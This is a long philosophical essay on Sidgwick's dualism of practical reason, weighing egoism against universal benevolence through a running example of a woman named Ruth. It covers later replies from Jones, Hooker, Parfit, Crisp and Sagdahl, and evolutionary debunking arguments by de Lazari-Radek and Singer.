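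Sidgwick also would not accept the belief merely because ethics needs it. In the first edition he calls it "a matter of life and death to the Practical Reason", but denies that this need is sufficient ground for believing it. He rejects what he calls the Kantian resource of treating our duties as God's commands while admitting that we cannot know there is a God. He could not imagine that state of mind except as a "momentary half-wilful irrationality" brought on by philosophical despair.

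Sidgwick leaves some room to reconsider his refusal. He says that if the natural sciences also rest on assumptions we accept only because we are strongly disposed to and because they hold our beliefs together, it is harder to reject a similar assumption in ethics without "opening the door to universal scepticism". He leaves the question to general philosophy. The comparison seems weak, because scientists rely on the uniformity of nature in every prediction they make and would soon notice if it failed, whereas Sidgwick himself had called the belief in a moral order "unverifiable by experience" in the first edition.

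In 1882 Sidgwick helped found the Society for Psychical Research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his wife Eleanor hoped its investigations might support belief in life after death, which they considered vital to morality. The results were less conclusive than they had hoped. Survival alone would not have solved the problem, since Ruth would also need to know that the next life makes up for what she gave up in this one. In *Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason*, Frankena (1974) agrees with Sidgwick that practical reason needs some postulate but suggests that it may not have to be theological.

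### Two endings

The first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* ends with the word "failure". Sidgwick writes there that if we reject the belief in a moral order, "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos", and the long effort to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail.

Readers objected strongly to this chapter. In the preface to the second edition, Sidgwick says he yielded to them as far as he could by changing the chapter's opening and cutting most of its final paragraph. He kept the main discussion, which he still thought indispensable.

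In the calmer ending of the seventh edition, Sidgwick says that without a solution we would not have to abandon morality, but only "the idea of rationalising it completely". We would still want people to follow rules that promote the general happiness, and in ordinary cases, where duty and interest agree, we would still have decisive reason to do our duty. In the rarer cases where they conflict, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side". We would then act on whichever non-rational impulses were stronger, so Ruth might go out of pity or stay because she dreads being lonely.

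This limits the damage, but the problem is the same. In both versions Sidgwick speaks of a fundamental contradiction and concludes that, if it stands, our apparent intuitions about reasonable conduct are illusory. The later version is in one way more favourable to egoism. The first edition's chapter begins by attributing the egoist's case to "others who will say" it, although Sidgwick sides with Butler at the end. In the seventh edition he says at the outset that he shares the conviction, and he supports it with the passage about the distinction between individuals, which the first edition's chapter lacks.

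### Jones's defence

E. E. Constance Jones, a logician who studied under Sidgwick and became head of Girton College, Cambridge, thought the dualism was a merit of his theory. She defended it in her 1917 paper "Practical Dualism". Ben Colburn's edited collection *Methods in Ethics* (2015) reprints the paper with a commentary by the moral philosopher Brad Hooker. Jones thought it fairly common for people to recognize only duty in theory but pay disproportionate attention to their own interests in practice. She preferred a doctrine that openly recognizes the claims of both duty and self-interest as rational. She also hoped that rulers and teachers could reduce the conflict between them by making it in people's interest to do good.

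Jones's original argument is that benevolence already contains self-love. I have reason to promote your happiness only if it is valuable to you. But I cannot feel your happiness, so I can only judge its value to you from the value mine has to me. If benevolence is rational, it must also be rational for me to value my own happiness. She concludes that any contradiction between the two principles is already implicit in benevolence, and that every utilitarian is therefore a practical dualist.

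Hooker replies that this depends on what benevolence means. If it means equal concern for everyone, it unsurprisingly includes concern for oneself. If it means concern only for other people, as Jones often suggests, it does not include concern for one's own good as an end. Jones also adopts Samuel Clarke's formula that we should do all the good we can to our fellow creatures, but Hooker points out that someone who followed this literally would starve to death to give others some small comfort.

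His main criticism is that Jones overlooks the difference, which Ross drew about a decade later, between a reason that can be outweighed and a decisive one. The value of Ruth's happiness gives her some reason to stay. A utilitarian accepts this and has already subtracted her loss from the total. But an egoist believes that her loss settles what she should do, however much her patients would gain. Jones's argument shows at most that Ruth's happiness matters, which is not enough to show that she would be irrational to give it up.

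### Contradiction, permission or gap

Hooker thinks Sidgwick meant both principles to be decisive. On this reading, it is true that Ruth ought, all things considered, to go, and also true that she ought to stay. These claims cannot both be true, so at least one of the principles behind them is false, however evident it seems. Sidgwick requires self-evident propositions to be consistent with each other, so neither principle has the highest certainty. Ruth must then find out which to reject.

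Skorupski thinks this contradiction is hard to state. Suppose that, according to egoism, only an act's effects on the agent's own good give her a reason to do it, and that, according to the opposing view, only its effects on everyone's good do. The two views then contradict each other whatever the world is like. Even if God rewarded Ruth for going, they would still give different reasons why she should go. But Sidgwick thought a just God would remove the contradiction. If we instead treat each kind of effect as one source of reasons among others, the views are compatible, and one could try to weigh the two kinds of reason against each other. Sidgwick would then not have needed God to avoid chaos. Skorupski could not find a coherent formulation between these two.

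Orsi (2008), in *The Dualism of the Practical Reason*, proposes that the principles are logically compatible but conflict in practice, though both concern what we ought to do all things considered. One can make sense of this by dropping the word "only" and saying that an act's being best for the agent is enough to make it what she ought to do, and so is its being best for everyone. A driver with standing orders always to take the shortest road and always to take the flattest can obey both in a country where the shortest road is always the flattest, but elsewhere he will sooner or later have to disobey one. Similarly, Ruth can follow both principles if God makes duty and interest coincide, but they require incompatible acts of her if nobody does. This fits Sidgwick's statement that the contradiction follows from denying the connection between virtue and self-interest.

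Orsi rejects a more comfortable reading, on which Ruth has sufficient reason for either choice and could go or stay without being irrational. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text. If both choices were permissible, there would be no contradiction and Sidgwick would have had little to despair over. Sidgwick also says that a person may accept benevolence and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness, which is much stronger than thinking he is free to keep it.

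David Phillips, whose view Skorupski discusses, suggests that there may be no answer in such cases. Ruth rationally ought to do what is best for herself and for everyone, but where these differ, it is indeterminate what she ought to do. This differs from saying that both choices are permitted. On the permissive view, a friend advising Ruth could truthfully tell her that both are reasonable, but if it is indeterminate what she ought to do, the friend could not say that of either one. The suggestion matches Sidgwick's remark about practical reason ceasing to be a motive. Skorupski objects that it doesn't explain why, if Ruth ought to do an act because it is best for her, that should stop being so when another act is better for other people.

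Orsi's reading seems the best of these, because it explains both why Sidgwick spoke of a contradiction and why he thought God could resolve it. The idea of a gap describes well what Ruth would be left with if nothing resolved the contradiction.

All these readings have trouble with compromise. Skorupski imagines a soldier, Fred, whose position is attacked with a grenade. Fred's best chance of surviving is to run away, but he would save the most people by throwing himself on the grenade. Most of us would drop to the ground, which is the one option that neither principle supports. Ruth might likewise offer to run the clinic for five years instead of twenty, with a quarter of the sacrifice and a quarter of the benefit to her patients. Many people would think this sensible, but she would be happier staying at home and would do more good serving the full term.

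## Attempts to weigh self-interest against the general good

Sidgwick thought that only a just God, or an impersonal law with the same effect, could make duty and interest always agree. David Gauthier and David Brink later tried to reconcile them without either. Gauthier derived moral constraints from self-interest, and Brink widened the idea of a person's own good to include part of other people's good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that neither proposal resolves the dualism, according to the chapter abstracts in *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, his review of their book, Schultz quotes their warning that the cracks the dualism causes in ethics "threaten to bring down the entire structure".

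### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier starts from people who care only about their own interests and argues that they would be rational to accept some moral constraints. Suppose two farmers, Hal and Jo, have crops that ripen in different weeks, Jo's first. Each gains 10 from being helped with the harvest and loses 4 by helping, so each ends up 6 better off if both help. Once Hal has helped Jo, she would be 4 better off staying at home when his turn comes. But if Hal can tell beforehand that she would do this, he won't help her, and she gets nothing.

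Gauthier concludes that Jo does best by becoming someone who actually repays help. He adds that if having this disposition is rational for her, so is acting on it. This inference is doubtful, because a disposition can benefit someone even though some of the acts it leads to do not.

Even if the last step works, the argument covers only people who have something to offer. Ruth's patients cannot help her, so she loses nothing by leaving them out of the bargain. The same goes for animals and for people not yet born, whose happiness Sidgwick also counted. Gauthier gives self-interested people a reason to deal honestly with each other, but Sidgwick already thought that duty and self-interest usually coincide in such dealings, and he was trying to resolve the cases where they conflict.

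### Brink's larger self

Brink begins with what connects a person to her own future. Next year, for example, Ruth will remember this year and continue her present plans. She also shares memories and plans with her partner, and over the years each has shaped how the other thinks. If the links to her future self make her happiness next year part of her own good, the similar but weaker links to her partner make his happiness part of it too. She then has a self-interested reason to help him, apart from any pleasure she gets from seeing him happy.

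This narrows the gap between egoism and benevolence where people are close, but Ruth's patients are strangers. Suppose her good includes half of her partner's and friends' gains and losses and a tenth of her patients'. If she goes to the clinic, she loses 60 of her own happiness and 20 as her share of the 40 that her partner and friends lose. She gains 50 as her share of her patients' 500. She is still 30 worse off, and her ties at home have increased her loss. Going would be better for her only if her good included more than 16 percent of her patients' gains. If it included everyone's good equally, egoism would coincide completely with utilitarianism, but only because "her own good" would then mean the general good.

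In *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason* (1988), Brink also suggests, based on Sidgwick's moral psychology and epistemology, that Sidgwick's considered view treats utilitarianism as the correct theory of morality and egoism as the correct theory of individual rationality, rather than as rival moral theories. This would remove the contradiction, since it could be rational for Ruth to stay even if she were morally required to go, but she would still have to decide what to do.

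Kant excluded self-interest from ethics by arguing that what everyone inevitably wants cannot be a duty. De Lazari-Radek explains in *Dualizm rozumu praktycznego* (2011) that Sidgwick could not use this argument because he thought many of our impulses aim at things other than our own pleasure. On his view, people don't inevitably pursue their own good, so reason may require them to. Singer and de Lazari-Radek see nothing to gain from defining ethics to exclude egoism, because the egoist can reply "so much the worse for ethics" and still claim that he has decisive reason to do what is best for himself.

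### Giving both reasons weight

Parfit and Crisp question an assumption that Gauthier and Brink leave unchallenged, that if self-interest gives us any reasons, those reasons always settle what it is rational to do. Parfit tries to show that they don't with a case that Chappell describes in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021). A man chooses a painful death to save several other people. He is thinking clearly and knows the facts, including that the rest of his life would have been well worth living and free of remorse. Egoism implies that his choice is irrational, but it is hard to see why anyone who isn't an egoist should agree.

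Benevolence may not always be decisive either. Crisp suggests that both principles state reasons that have some weight but can be outweighed. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016), he says that Sidgwick failed to consider this view, perhaps because he left no room for judgment in particular cases. Crisp shows the view's appeal with an example. You must go through one of two doors. If you go through the first, you will feel a slight twinge in your leg. If you go through the second, you will feel nothing, but a stranger out of sight will get an extremely painful electric shock. Nearly everyone thinks you should accept the twinge, and not only from the moral point of view.

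Parfit took Sidgwick's difficulty to be that comparing the two kinds of reason would require a third, neutral standpoint. He replied that we can compare them from the standpoint we actually have. Hambly (2024) largely agrees in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*. If you imagine dividing a benefit between two strangers, and then imagine being one of them, you may notice an extra reason to favour that one. The change of standpoint helped you notice the reason but did not create it, and you can still ask how strong it is.

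Parfit thought there were truths about how strong impartial and self-interested reasons are, but only imprecise ones. In *Conflicting Reasons* (2016), he holds that impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but that we often have sufficient reason to do what is better for ourselves and worse overall. A reason is sufficient if no stronger reason opposes it.

A simple model lets people multiply their own gains and losses by some weight. If Ruth goes, others gain 460 on balance and she loses 60, so she would have to count her own happiness nearly eight times as heavily as anyone else's for staying to be better. Suppose that any weight from one to ten is reasonable and no single weight is correct. Ruth then has sufficient reason for either choice, because going is better on some reasonable weights and staying is better on others. If the twinge is 1 and the shock is 100,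 no weight in this range justifies choosing the door with the shock.

This also shows why imprecision differs from a tie. If Ruth's reasons were exactly equal, one more patient at the clinic would be enough to decide between them. On the model, however, both choices remain reasonable when the patients' gain rises from 500 to 510. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, makes the general point that when two things are imprecisely equal, a further advantage to one need not make it better all things considered.

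### The shipwreck

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject giving self-interest any extra weight. They defend what Parfit called impartial rationalism, the view that we always have most reason to do what is impartially best. On this view, Ruth is mistaken about her reasons if she stays at home. *Bound to Aim at Good Generally* (Paytas 2015) also draws on Sidgwick to argue for impartialism about reasons.

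Parfit tested this view with a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger. You would have 30 more happy years, and she would have 35. Act consequentialists must hold that it is wrong to save yourself. But the outcome would be only slightly worse if you did, so Parfit says you have only a weak moral reason not to. You also have a strong self-interested reason to want your 30 years. He thinks the moral reason does not outweigh the self-interested one, and concludes that you have sufficient reason to act wrongly.

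Singer and de Lazari-Radek object that the moral reason is weak only from your own standpoint. From an impartial standpoint, you and the stranger each have a reason to hope to be saved, and hers is stronger because she has more years to lose. Parfit gets a weak moral reason by subtracting your 30 years from her 35, which leaves 5. He then weighs your 30 years against that 5, so he counts them twice.

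But Parfit can drop the word "weak" and keep his conclusion. He can compare her full 35 years with your 30 and say that you may give your own life somewhat more weight because it is yours. A weight of 1.2 is enough, since it raises your 30 years to 36. Singer and de Lazari-Radek therefore have to show that you may not give yourself even this much extra weight.

In correspondence with Singer and de Lazari-Radek, Parfit pointed out that your partial standpoint is also your actual standpoint, and that it is more plausible to tell people to ignore a partial standpoint than the one they actually occupy. Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant this, but think the important question is which standpoint is more likely to be rational. They offer an evolutionary argument against trusting our partial intuitions, and Parfit's own argument that who suffers a pain matters no more than when they suffer it. Parfit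 accepted that both arguments have some force. The only support they find for the partial standpoint is an appeal to the intuitions that the evolutionary argument is meant to discredit.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek have another reason to suspect Parfit's intuition. Many people, influenced partly by economics, assume that a reason for acting must start from something the agent wants. When they hear that you have a strong reason to save yourself, they may agree because they are thinking about what would motivate you. Parfit was asking about normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not you want to do it, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek doubt that people have clear intuitions about those. This may explain why some readers agree with Parfit, but it probably doesn't explain Parfit's own view, since he insisted on distinguishing normative reasons from motivation.

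### Newman and Emily Post

The nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman held that it would be less bad for all mankind to suffer the most extreme agony than for anyone to commit a single venial sin. Parfit called this view horrific, and thought it similarly indefensible to claim that a slight moral reason always outweighs even the strongest reason of self-interest.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that Newman's view is horrific because it gives so little weight to agony, not because it refuses to trade one kind of reason against another. They imagine Emily Post, the American authority on manners, borrowing Parfit's argument to protest that weak moral reasons cannot always outweigh the strongest reasons of etiquette, since that would be like Newman's view. Since nobody would accept this argument for etiquette, they think we should not accept Parfit's for self-interest.

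The reply defeats the comparison with Newman, but it does not show that self-interest is like etiquette. Parfit seems to have thought that etiquette gives us no reasons of its own. Most people believe their own future pain gives them a reason, and many believe it gives them a special one. Singer and de Lazari-Radek need an independent argument against that second belief.

### Does a divided reason undermine morality?

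In their book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer also objected that any form of the dualism undermines morality, because it lets people act wrongly without going against any decisive reason. Crisp gave as a counterexample a version in which benevolence outweighs self-interest except when the agent would have to bear a huge cost to give trivial benefits to very many people who are already much better off than she is. Most of us would hardly ever face such a choice, so we would still have to make nearly all the sacrifices that utilitarianism demands.

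In their reply, Singer and de Lazari-Radek conceded that their claim had been "too sweeping", since this version would not significantly undermine morality. But they asked Crisp to explain why the balance should favour benevolence so strongly once self-interest has weight of its own. The request is fair, because Crisp had described a possible view without giving grounds for its particular weights. If self-interest takes priority when the benefits are trivial, it is not obvious why it should not also do so when they are modest.

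Their original complaint would not have refuted the dualism even if it had been right. If people sometimes have sufficient reason to act wrongly, morality matters less than many of us hoped, but that is no evidence that they lack such reason. Parfit came to accept more than one limit on morality's authority. As de Lazari-Radek and Singer describe in their article on his act consequentialism, he treated impartial rationality in the last volume of *On What Matters* as an external rival to morality, much like egoism.

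### When and who

The argument about when and who begins with the egoist's attitude to time. Chappell presents it by comparing three principles:

- No preference is irrational merely because of what it is a preference for.
- It is irrational to prefer a much smaller benefit merely because it comes now and the larger one comes later.
- It is irrational to prefer a much smaller benefit merely because it comes to you and the larger one goes to someone else.

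Egoists accept the principle about time and reject the other two. Parfit thought this position unstable, because if I can ask why I should give up my happiness for other people, I can also ask why I should give up my happiness now for the sake of my later self. Sidgwick had already put the same question to the egoist in the *Methods*. An egoist will probably answer that a pain feels just as bad whenever it comes, so its date is irrelevant. But a pain also feels just as bad whoever has it, so by the same reasoning, whose pain it is should be irrelevant too.

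One way to restore consistency is to stop requiring people to care about their future at all. Parfit argued against this with the example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday, though he knows he will regret it. His preference seems irrational, which suggests that reason puts some limits on what we may prefer. If the egoist agrees and also accepts the analogy between times and persons, he has reason to move towards impartiality.

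The egoist can reject the analogy between Ruth's future self and other people. If Ruth has a painful treatment this year to avoid a worse one next year, she benefits from her own suffering, but she gets nothing back if she suffers to spare a patient. The egoist can add that the one who deliberates is a person who lasts for many years, so Ruth's present and later selves are not strangers to each other. He can grant that a patient's pain is as bad as hers and deny only that it gives her the same reason to act. Parfit eventually decided that his argument had some force but was not decisive, and he too appealed to the separateness of persons.

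### Whether the self is deep enough

The egoist's reply depends on an important difference between my later self and another person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that this difference is less deep than we think. He held that a person's existence over time consists in physical continuity and psychological continuity, such as memories and intentions that carry over from one day to the next. On his view, no soul or other "further fact" makes an experience mine.

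Parfit supported this with imagined cases of division. Suppose surgeons put each half of my brain into a different body, and two people wake up with my memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be me, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet each has the same relation to me that would have counted as my survival if the other half had failed. Parfit concluded that we should care about this psychological continuity, whether or not it amounts to identity. Some of the connections that make it up weaken with time. A boy who starts smoking may have only weak ties to the man of sixty who will suffer for it, and Parfit thought the boy might not be irrational to care less about that man.

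Parfit wrote that he had once felt imprisoned in a glass tunnel, with darkness at the end. After he changed his mind about personal identity, he still saw a difference between his life and other people's, "but the difference is less". If he is right, Sidgwick's "real and fundamental" distinction between individuals is a poor foundation for egoism.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, explains why an egoist need not concede. Even if Ruth is only a connected series of experiences, she is still one series, distinct from each of her patients, and she can hold that reason requires her to make her own series go as well as possible. Parfit's account lets her care equally about every part of it, and someone who believes in souls could care less about the distant future. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, also disputes the practical conclusions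 Parfit draws from his view of identity.

Crisp has become less confident in egoism because he now gives more credence to a Buddhist view on which there are moments of consciousness but no self that lasts from one to the next. If there is no lasting self, it is hard to say whose good the egoist should pursue. The utilitarian account of what is good survives, since the world can still contain more or less well-being. But Crisp notes that this account would no longer be linked to reasons for action, because talk of agents and actions is likely to disappear along with the self. Impartial rationalism is a view about what we have most reason to do, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer could not use this argument against egoism without giving up their own conclusion.

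Crisp also imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings waste value for no reason and another where they are entirely unselfish and give no weight to who they are. He finds the wasteful beings more open to the charge of irrationality. Most people would probably agree, but this shows at most that one may rationally ignore one's special connection to oneself. Impartial rationalists need the stronger claim that rationality requires ignoring it.

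### Sagdahl: no comparison at all

Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl's *Normative Pluralism* (2022), by contrast, denies that moral and prudential reasons have any relative strength, even an imprecise one. On this view, Ruth morally ought to go and prudentially ought to stay, and there is no further truth about what she ought to do. Sagdahl draws on a passage in the third edition of the *Methods*, where Sidgwick says that an individual is both a whole in himself and part of a larger whole, and that different things are reasonable for him to desire under each description.

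Hambly asks why there should be only two standpoints, since Ruth also belongs to a family and a nation. Sagdahl tentatively borrows an answer that Brink once developed from Kant. On this view, each of us is essentially both a rational agent and a particular rational agent, so some requirements concern rational agency in general and others concern our own. Hambly doubts that this yields prudence as we ordinarily understand it, because someone in chronic pain might benefit from dying even though death would end her agency.

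The view is hardest to accept in cases like the two doors. If morality and prudence really conflict there, Sagdahl cannot say that you ought, all things considered, to accept a twinge to save a stranger from agony. She suggests that they may not conflict, because being the kind of person who would inflict the shock is likely to make your life worse. This is less convincing for a hedonist, who can suppose that the person would feel no guilt and nobody would find out. Sagdahl also replies that such a person would be so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our intuition about what he ought to do. Hambly points out that this casts equal doubt on her claim that he has sufficient reason to spare the stranger.

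Spencer Case raises a related problem. Suppose Ruth has a third option, a post in her own city that would do as much good as the clinic and leave her as happy as staying where she is. She obviously ought to take it, and this seems to be a plain "ought" that takes account of both moral and prudential reasons. Sagdahl answers that morality and prudence are so entangled that each would favour the third option by itself. This answer again depends on Sagdahl's view of what is good for a person.

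Hambly thinks one could keep Sagdahl's claim that the reasons are not comparable without giving up the plain "ought". On this view, Ruth ought either to go or to stay, but it is not true that she ought to go, nor is it true that she ought to stay. This would explain why other options are mistakes, but it would also make her compromise of five years at the clinic a mistake. A single exact weight on her own happiness doesn't favour the compromise either. If going is worth the loss to her, twenty years are better than five, and if it isn't, she should stay at home. Parfit's imprecise weighing allows the compromise, because neither staying nor serving all twenty years is better than five years on every reasonable weight.

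## The evolutionary argument against egoism

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject every proposal to count Ruth's own happiness more heavily than her patients'. Their main argument, published in 2012, is that evolution explains her belief that she has a special reason to favour herself, and would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. This is a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief is unjustified because its origin has nothing to do with its truth. Crisp mentions a standard example, the belief that incest is wrong, which may have arisen because relationships between families made societies more stable and genetic disorders less likely.

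### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), published three years before the *Methods*, Charles Darwin suggested that if human beings had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Our sense of duty thus seems to depend on how our species happens to live. Darwin himself did not draw a sceptical conclusion from this.

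Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely want a milder way to limit the hive's population. If it could reason, it might ask whether less killing would be enough. Drawing on Sidgwick, De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that Darwin's example may cast doubt on particular rules of common-sense morality but does not undermine a principle as abstract as utilitarianism. A rule about killing fertile daughters makes sense only for creatures that live in hives, but both bees and humans could ask what would be best for everyone.

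In *The theory of evolution in its application to practice* (1876), Sidgwick agreed with Darwin that the most important function of the moral sense is to enforce habits that no human society can do without. But he thought we still need utilitarianism to specify what it means for a society to do well.

Sidgwick also denied that we should distrust a belief merely because it has causes. All beliefs have causes, including the belief that evolution shaped our morals. Kahane, in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), agrees but points out that this does not answer the modern challenge, which is that evolution may have given us our moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true. If I think it is ten o'clock because a working clock shows ten, the cause of my belief is no reason to doubt it. But if the clock has stopped, I would have believed it was ten whatever the time was. I might still be right,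 but I have no reason to think so.

### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street developed this challenge in 2006 against moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. For example, people who cared about their children left more descendants than people who did not. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

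If evolution shaped our values in ways unrelated to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for most of our moral beliefs to be true.

Parents who feel that they ought to feed their children usually feed them, and the children survive. This explains why the feeling spread, whether or not there is any moral truth about feeding children. The claim that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognize moral truths is also a scientific hypothesis, but a more complicated one.

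Street concludes that we should give up realism. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, evolution could not have led those attitudes away from an independent truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot give up realism, because they follow Sidgwick in treating the axioms as objective truths that we grasp by reason.

### The 2012 argument

They grant that Street's argument undermines many of our moral beliefs but deny that it undermines all of them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

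1. We have the best grounds for trusting an intuition when it seems self-evident on careful reflection, other careful thinkers agree with it, and there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or another process that does not track the truth.
2. Universal benevolence meets all three conditions.
3. Egoism fails the last condition, because evolution explains why people believe it.
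4. When two intuitions conflict and only one of them has an explanation of this kind, we should prefer the other.
5. So we should prefer universal benevolence to egoism.

Sidgwick had already required self-evidence and agreement. The argument against egoism depends mostly on the new condition, about a belief's origins, because Sidgwick found egoism as evident as benevolence.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence of agreement on benevolence. They also argue that evolution would not have produced a belief in it. Someone who gave her food to any stranger who needed it more would probably have raised fewer children than her neighbours.

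They must still explain how we came to believe in universal benevolence, and they answer that we reached it by reasoning. Our ancestors needed reason to solve practical problems, and the same ability lets us do advanced physics, which did nothing for their survival. Hauskeller, in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), quotes their suggestion that reason "comes as a package" that evolution could not economically divide. If so, we may be able to grasp moral truths even though doing so never helped anyone survive. Our belief in the principle would also be no coincidence, because we should expect rational beings to converge on a truth that reason can discover.

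If the argument works, Ruth has most reason to run the clinic. She may still feel that it would be irrational to sacrifice her own happiness, but she should give that feeling little weight. *Evolution and utilitarianism* (Jaquet, 2018) describes the argument's use also against most deontological beliefs, which hold that some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than their consequences.

### Do careful thinkers agree?

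Crisp doubts that the religious and philosophical traditions support universal benevolence. Most of them teach people to do good within particular roles, such as parent and child, or as part of a system of mutual obligations. This is very different from claiming that everyone's good matters equally in determining what I should do. An egoist could also point out that the same traditions widely regard some self-love as reasonable, or even as a duty.

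Crisp is also surprised that de Lazari-Radek and Singer repeat without question Sidgwick's statement that it is "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to other people whose happiness depends equally on us. He suspects that most rational people would disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that we may be able to justify special duties to our children, but not merely by pointing out how strongly we feel about them. Crisp accepts this, and says the point applies equally to benevolence and egoism.

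The traditions offer some support for a weaker claim, since many of them teach that a stranger's suffering matters and that we should sometimes relieve it even when doing so leaves us worse off. But someone can believe this and still think that Ruth may stay at home, so the weaker claim does not settle the dispute with the egoist.

### Brothers and cousins

Crisp's main objection is that evolution does not favour egoism either. We should expect it to produce something closer to kin altruism, a readiness to make sacrifices for relatives. When asked whether he would die for his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins. On average we share half our genes with a full brother and an eighth with a first cousin, so saving that many relatives would preserve only as many copies of his genes as his death would lose. As Singer and de Lazari-Radek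 point out, someone trying to spread his genes as widely as possible would have to die only if it saved at least three brothers or nine cousins.

Suppose a man can save other people only by giving up his own life. Each of them would live as long and as happily as he would, with the same prospects of having children, and he has no particular affection for any of them. The table shows whether he should sacrifice himself under each principle.

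| | One brother | Three brothers | Nine cousins | Three strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what is best for yourself | No | No | No | No |
| Spread your genes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do what is best for everyone | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that we should not expect evolution to select for egoism itself, but they argue that egoism is closer than universal benevolence to what it would select for. Acting in one's own interests rarely conflicts with spreading one's genes, since in ordinary life people who look after themselves also improve their chances of having children and helping their relatives. Even when a person's interests conflict with those of his relatives, it is often hard to tell which choice would do more to spread his genes, because if he survives he may be able to help them later. When he makes a sacrifice for strangers, there is seldom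 any genetic benefit to offset his loss.

Crisp also claimed that egoism requires us not to care about our own children, and to refuse to make even a trivial sacrifice that might save them from great suffering. Singer and de Lazari-Radek, who are both parents, found this surprising. Normal parents love their children, so their own lives go worse when their children suffer, which often gives them a self-interested reason to help.

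This answers Crisp about small sacrifices but is less convincing about large ones. Suppose a father can save his adult daughter only by dying. On Sidgwick's hedonistic version of egoism, he should do so only if losing her would leave him with no surplus of happiness for the rest of his life. But if he is too old to have more children and she is not, dying to save her may well help spread his genes. Many parents would feel that they ought to save their child, and evolution explains this conviction better than it explains egoism.

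Hooker argues in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016) that evolutionary explanations have to be comparative, because a characteristic spreads by doing better than some alternative. Belief in egoism would probably spread faster than belief in utilitarianism, but we would not expect it to do better than the belief that one should sacrifice oneself whenever this leaves more surviving descendants.

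Kahane thinks the argument is aimed at the wrong belief. Evolution may well explain why we believe we have reason to promote our own good, but utilitarians share that belief, since each person's good is part of the general good. Egoists also believe that nothing else gives us any reason to act. Evolutionary theorists have long argued that a thoroughly selfish person would have done badly in the small, close communities where our ancestors lived, even if he tried to hide his selfishness. Kahane suggests that evolution is more likely to explain why most people reject egoism.

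He thinks a better target would be the common belief that we have reason to give priority to ourselves and our relatives. The argument would then be less effective against Sidgwick's egoist, who makes a more extreme claim, but more effective against Parfit. In the shipwreck case, Parfit needs only the modest claim that you may give your own life some extra weight. If evolution would have led us to believe this whether or not it were true, our confidence in it is poor evidence for it.

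A defender of the argument might reply that egoism is just this natural bias taken to an extreme. But Crisp says that universal benevolence also extends an evolved concern, making our concern for other people more impartial just as egoism makes our concern for ourselves more partial. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that evolution would lead us to care about relatives, people we can cooperate with, and members of our own group, which typically had no more than 200 people. It would not lead us to care about outsiders who could do nothing for us. They think reason must have led us from there to universal benevolence.

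The egoist can say that he too reached his view by reasoning about the concerns he started with. He began by caring most about himself, then his children, then his cousins. On reflection, he could find no reason why his cousins' happiness should matter to him except when it affected his own.

### Jack's mother and daughter

Hooker also argues that some of common-sense morality survives the evolutionary test. He imagines a man named Jack who is too old to have more children. Jack can help his very elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. He has made no relevant promises and is on good terms with both women. If he can do much more for his mother than for his daughter or himself, common-sense morality requires him to help his mother. But if he wanted to spread his genes, he would help his daughter, who may still have children.

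Hooker concludes that evolution cannot easily explain the belief that we should give a large benefit to an infertile relative rather than a small one to a fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree, but reply that this belief follows from universal benevolence. Other things being equal, a utilitarian would also give the larger benefit. To show that a distinctively common-sense belief survives the evolutionary argument, Hooker needs a case where family ties make a difference.

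They suggest adding a stranger who would gain even more. Suppose Jack can give 10 units of benefit to his mother, 3 to his daughter or 12 to the stranger. A utilitarian would help the stranger, but common-sense morality probably still favours his mother. Since helping her would not spread his genes, evolution does not directly explain this verdict either. Singer and de Lazari-Radek offer another explanation. We learn morality from our parents and other elders, most of whom are parents themselves, so it would not be surprising if they taught us to favour people like them.

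This is possible, but they give no evidence that the belief arose this way. If a possible explanation is enough to discredit a belief, universal benevolence could be discredited too. Hooker suggests that it might have spread because people associated it with a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. Kahane warns against both speculative evolutionary stories and confident claims that evolution could never explain a given belief. He observes that philosophers tend to find such explanations for the views they already reject.

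### Arithmetic and reason

Crisp replies that even if evolution explains the belief in egoism, the explanation need not discredit it, because arithmetic was also useful to our ancestors and that gives us no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that arithmetic was useful because it was accurate. If seven wolves went into a wood and five more followed, someone who thought there were only ten might take a fatal risk. But a parent who believed that her children mattered more than other people's would have looked after them just as well whether or not the belief was true. Evolution could therefore correct bad arithmetic but had no similar way to correct false moral beliefs.

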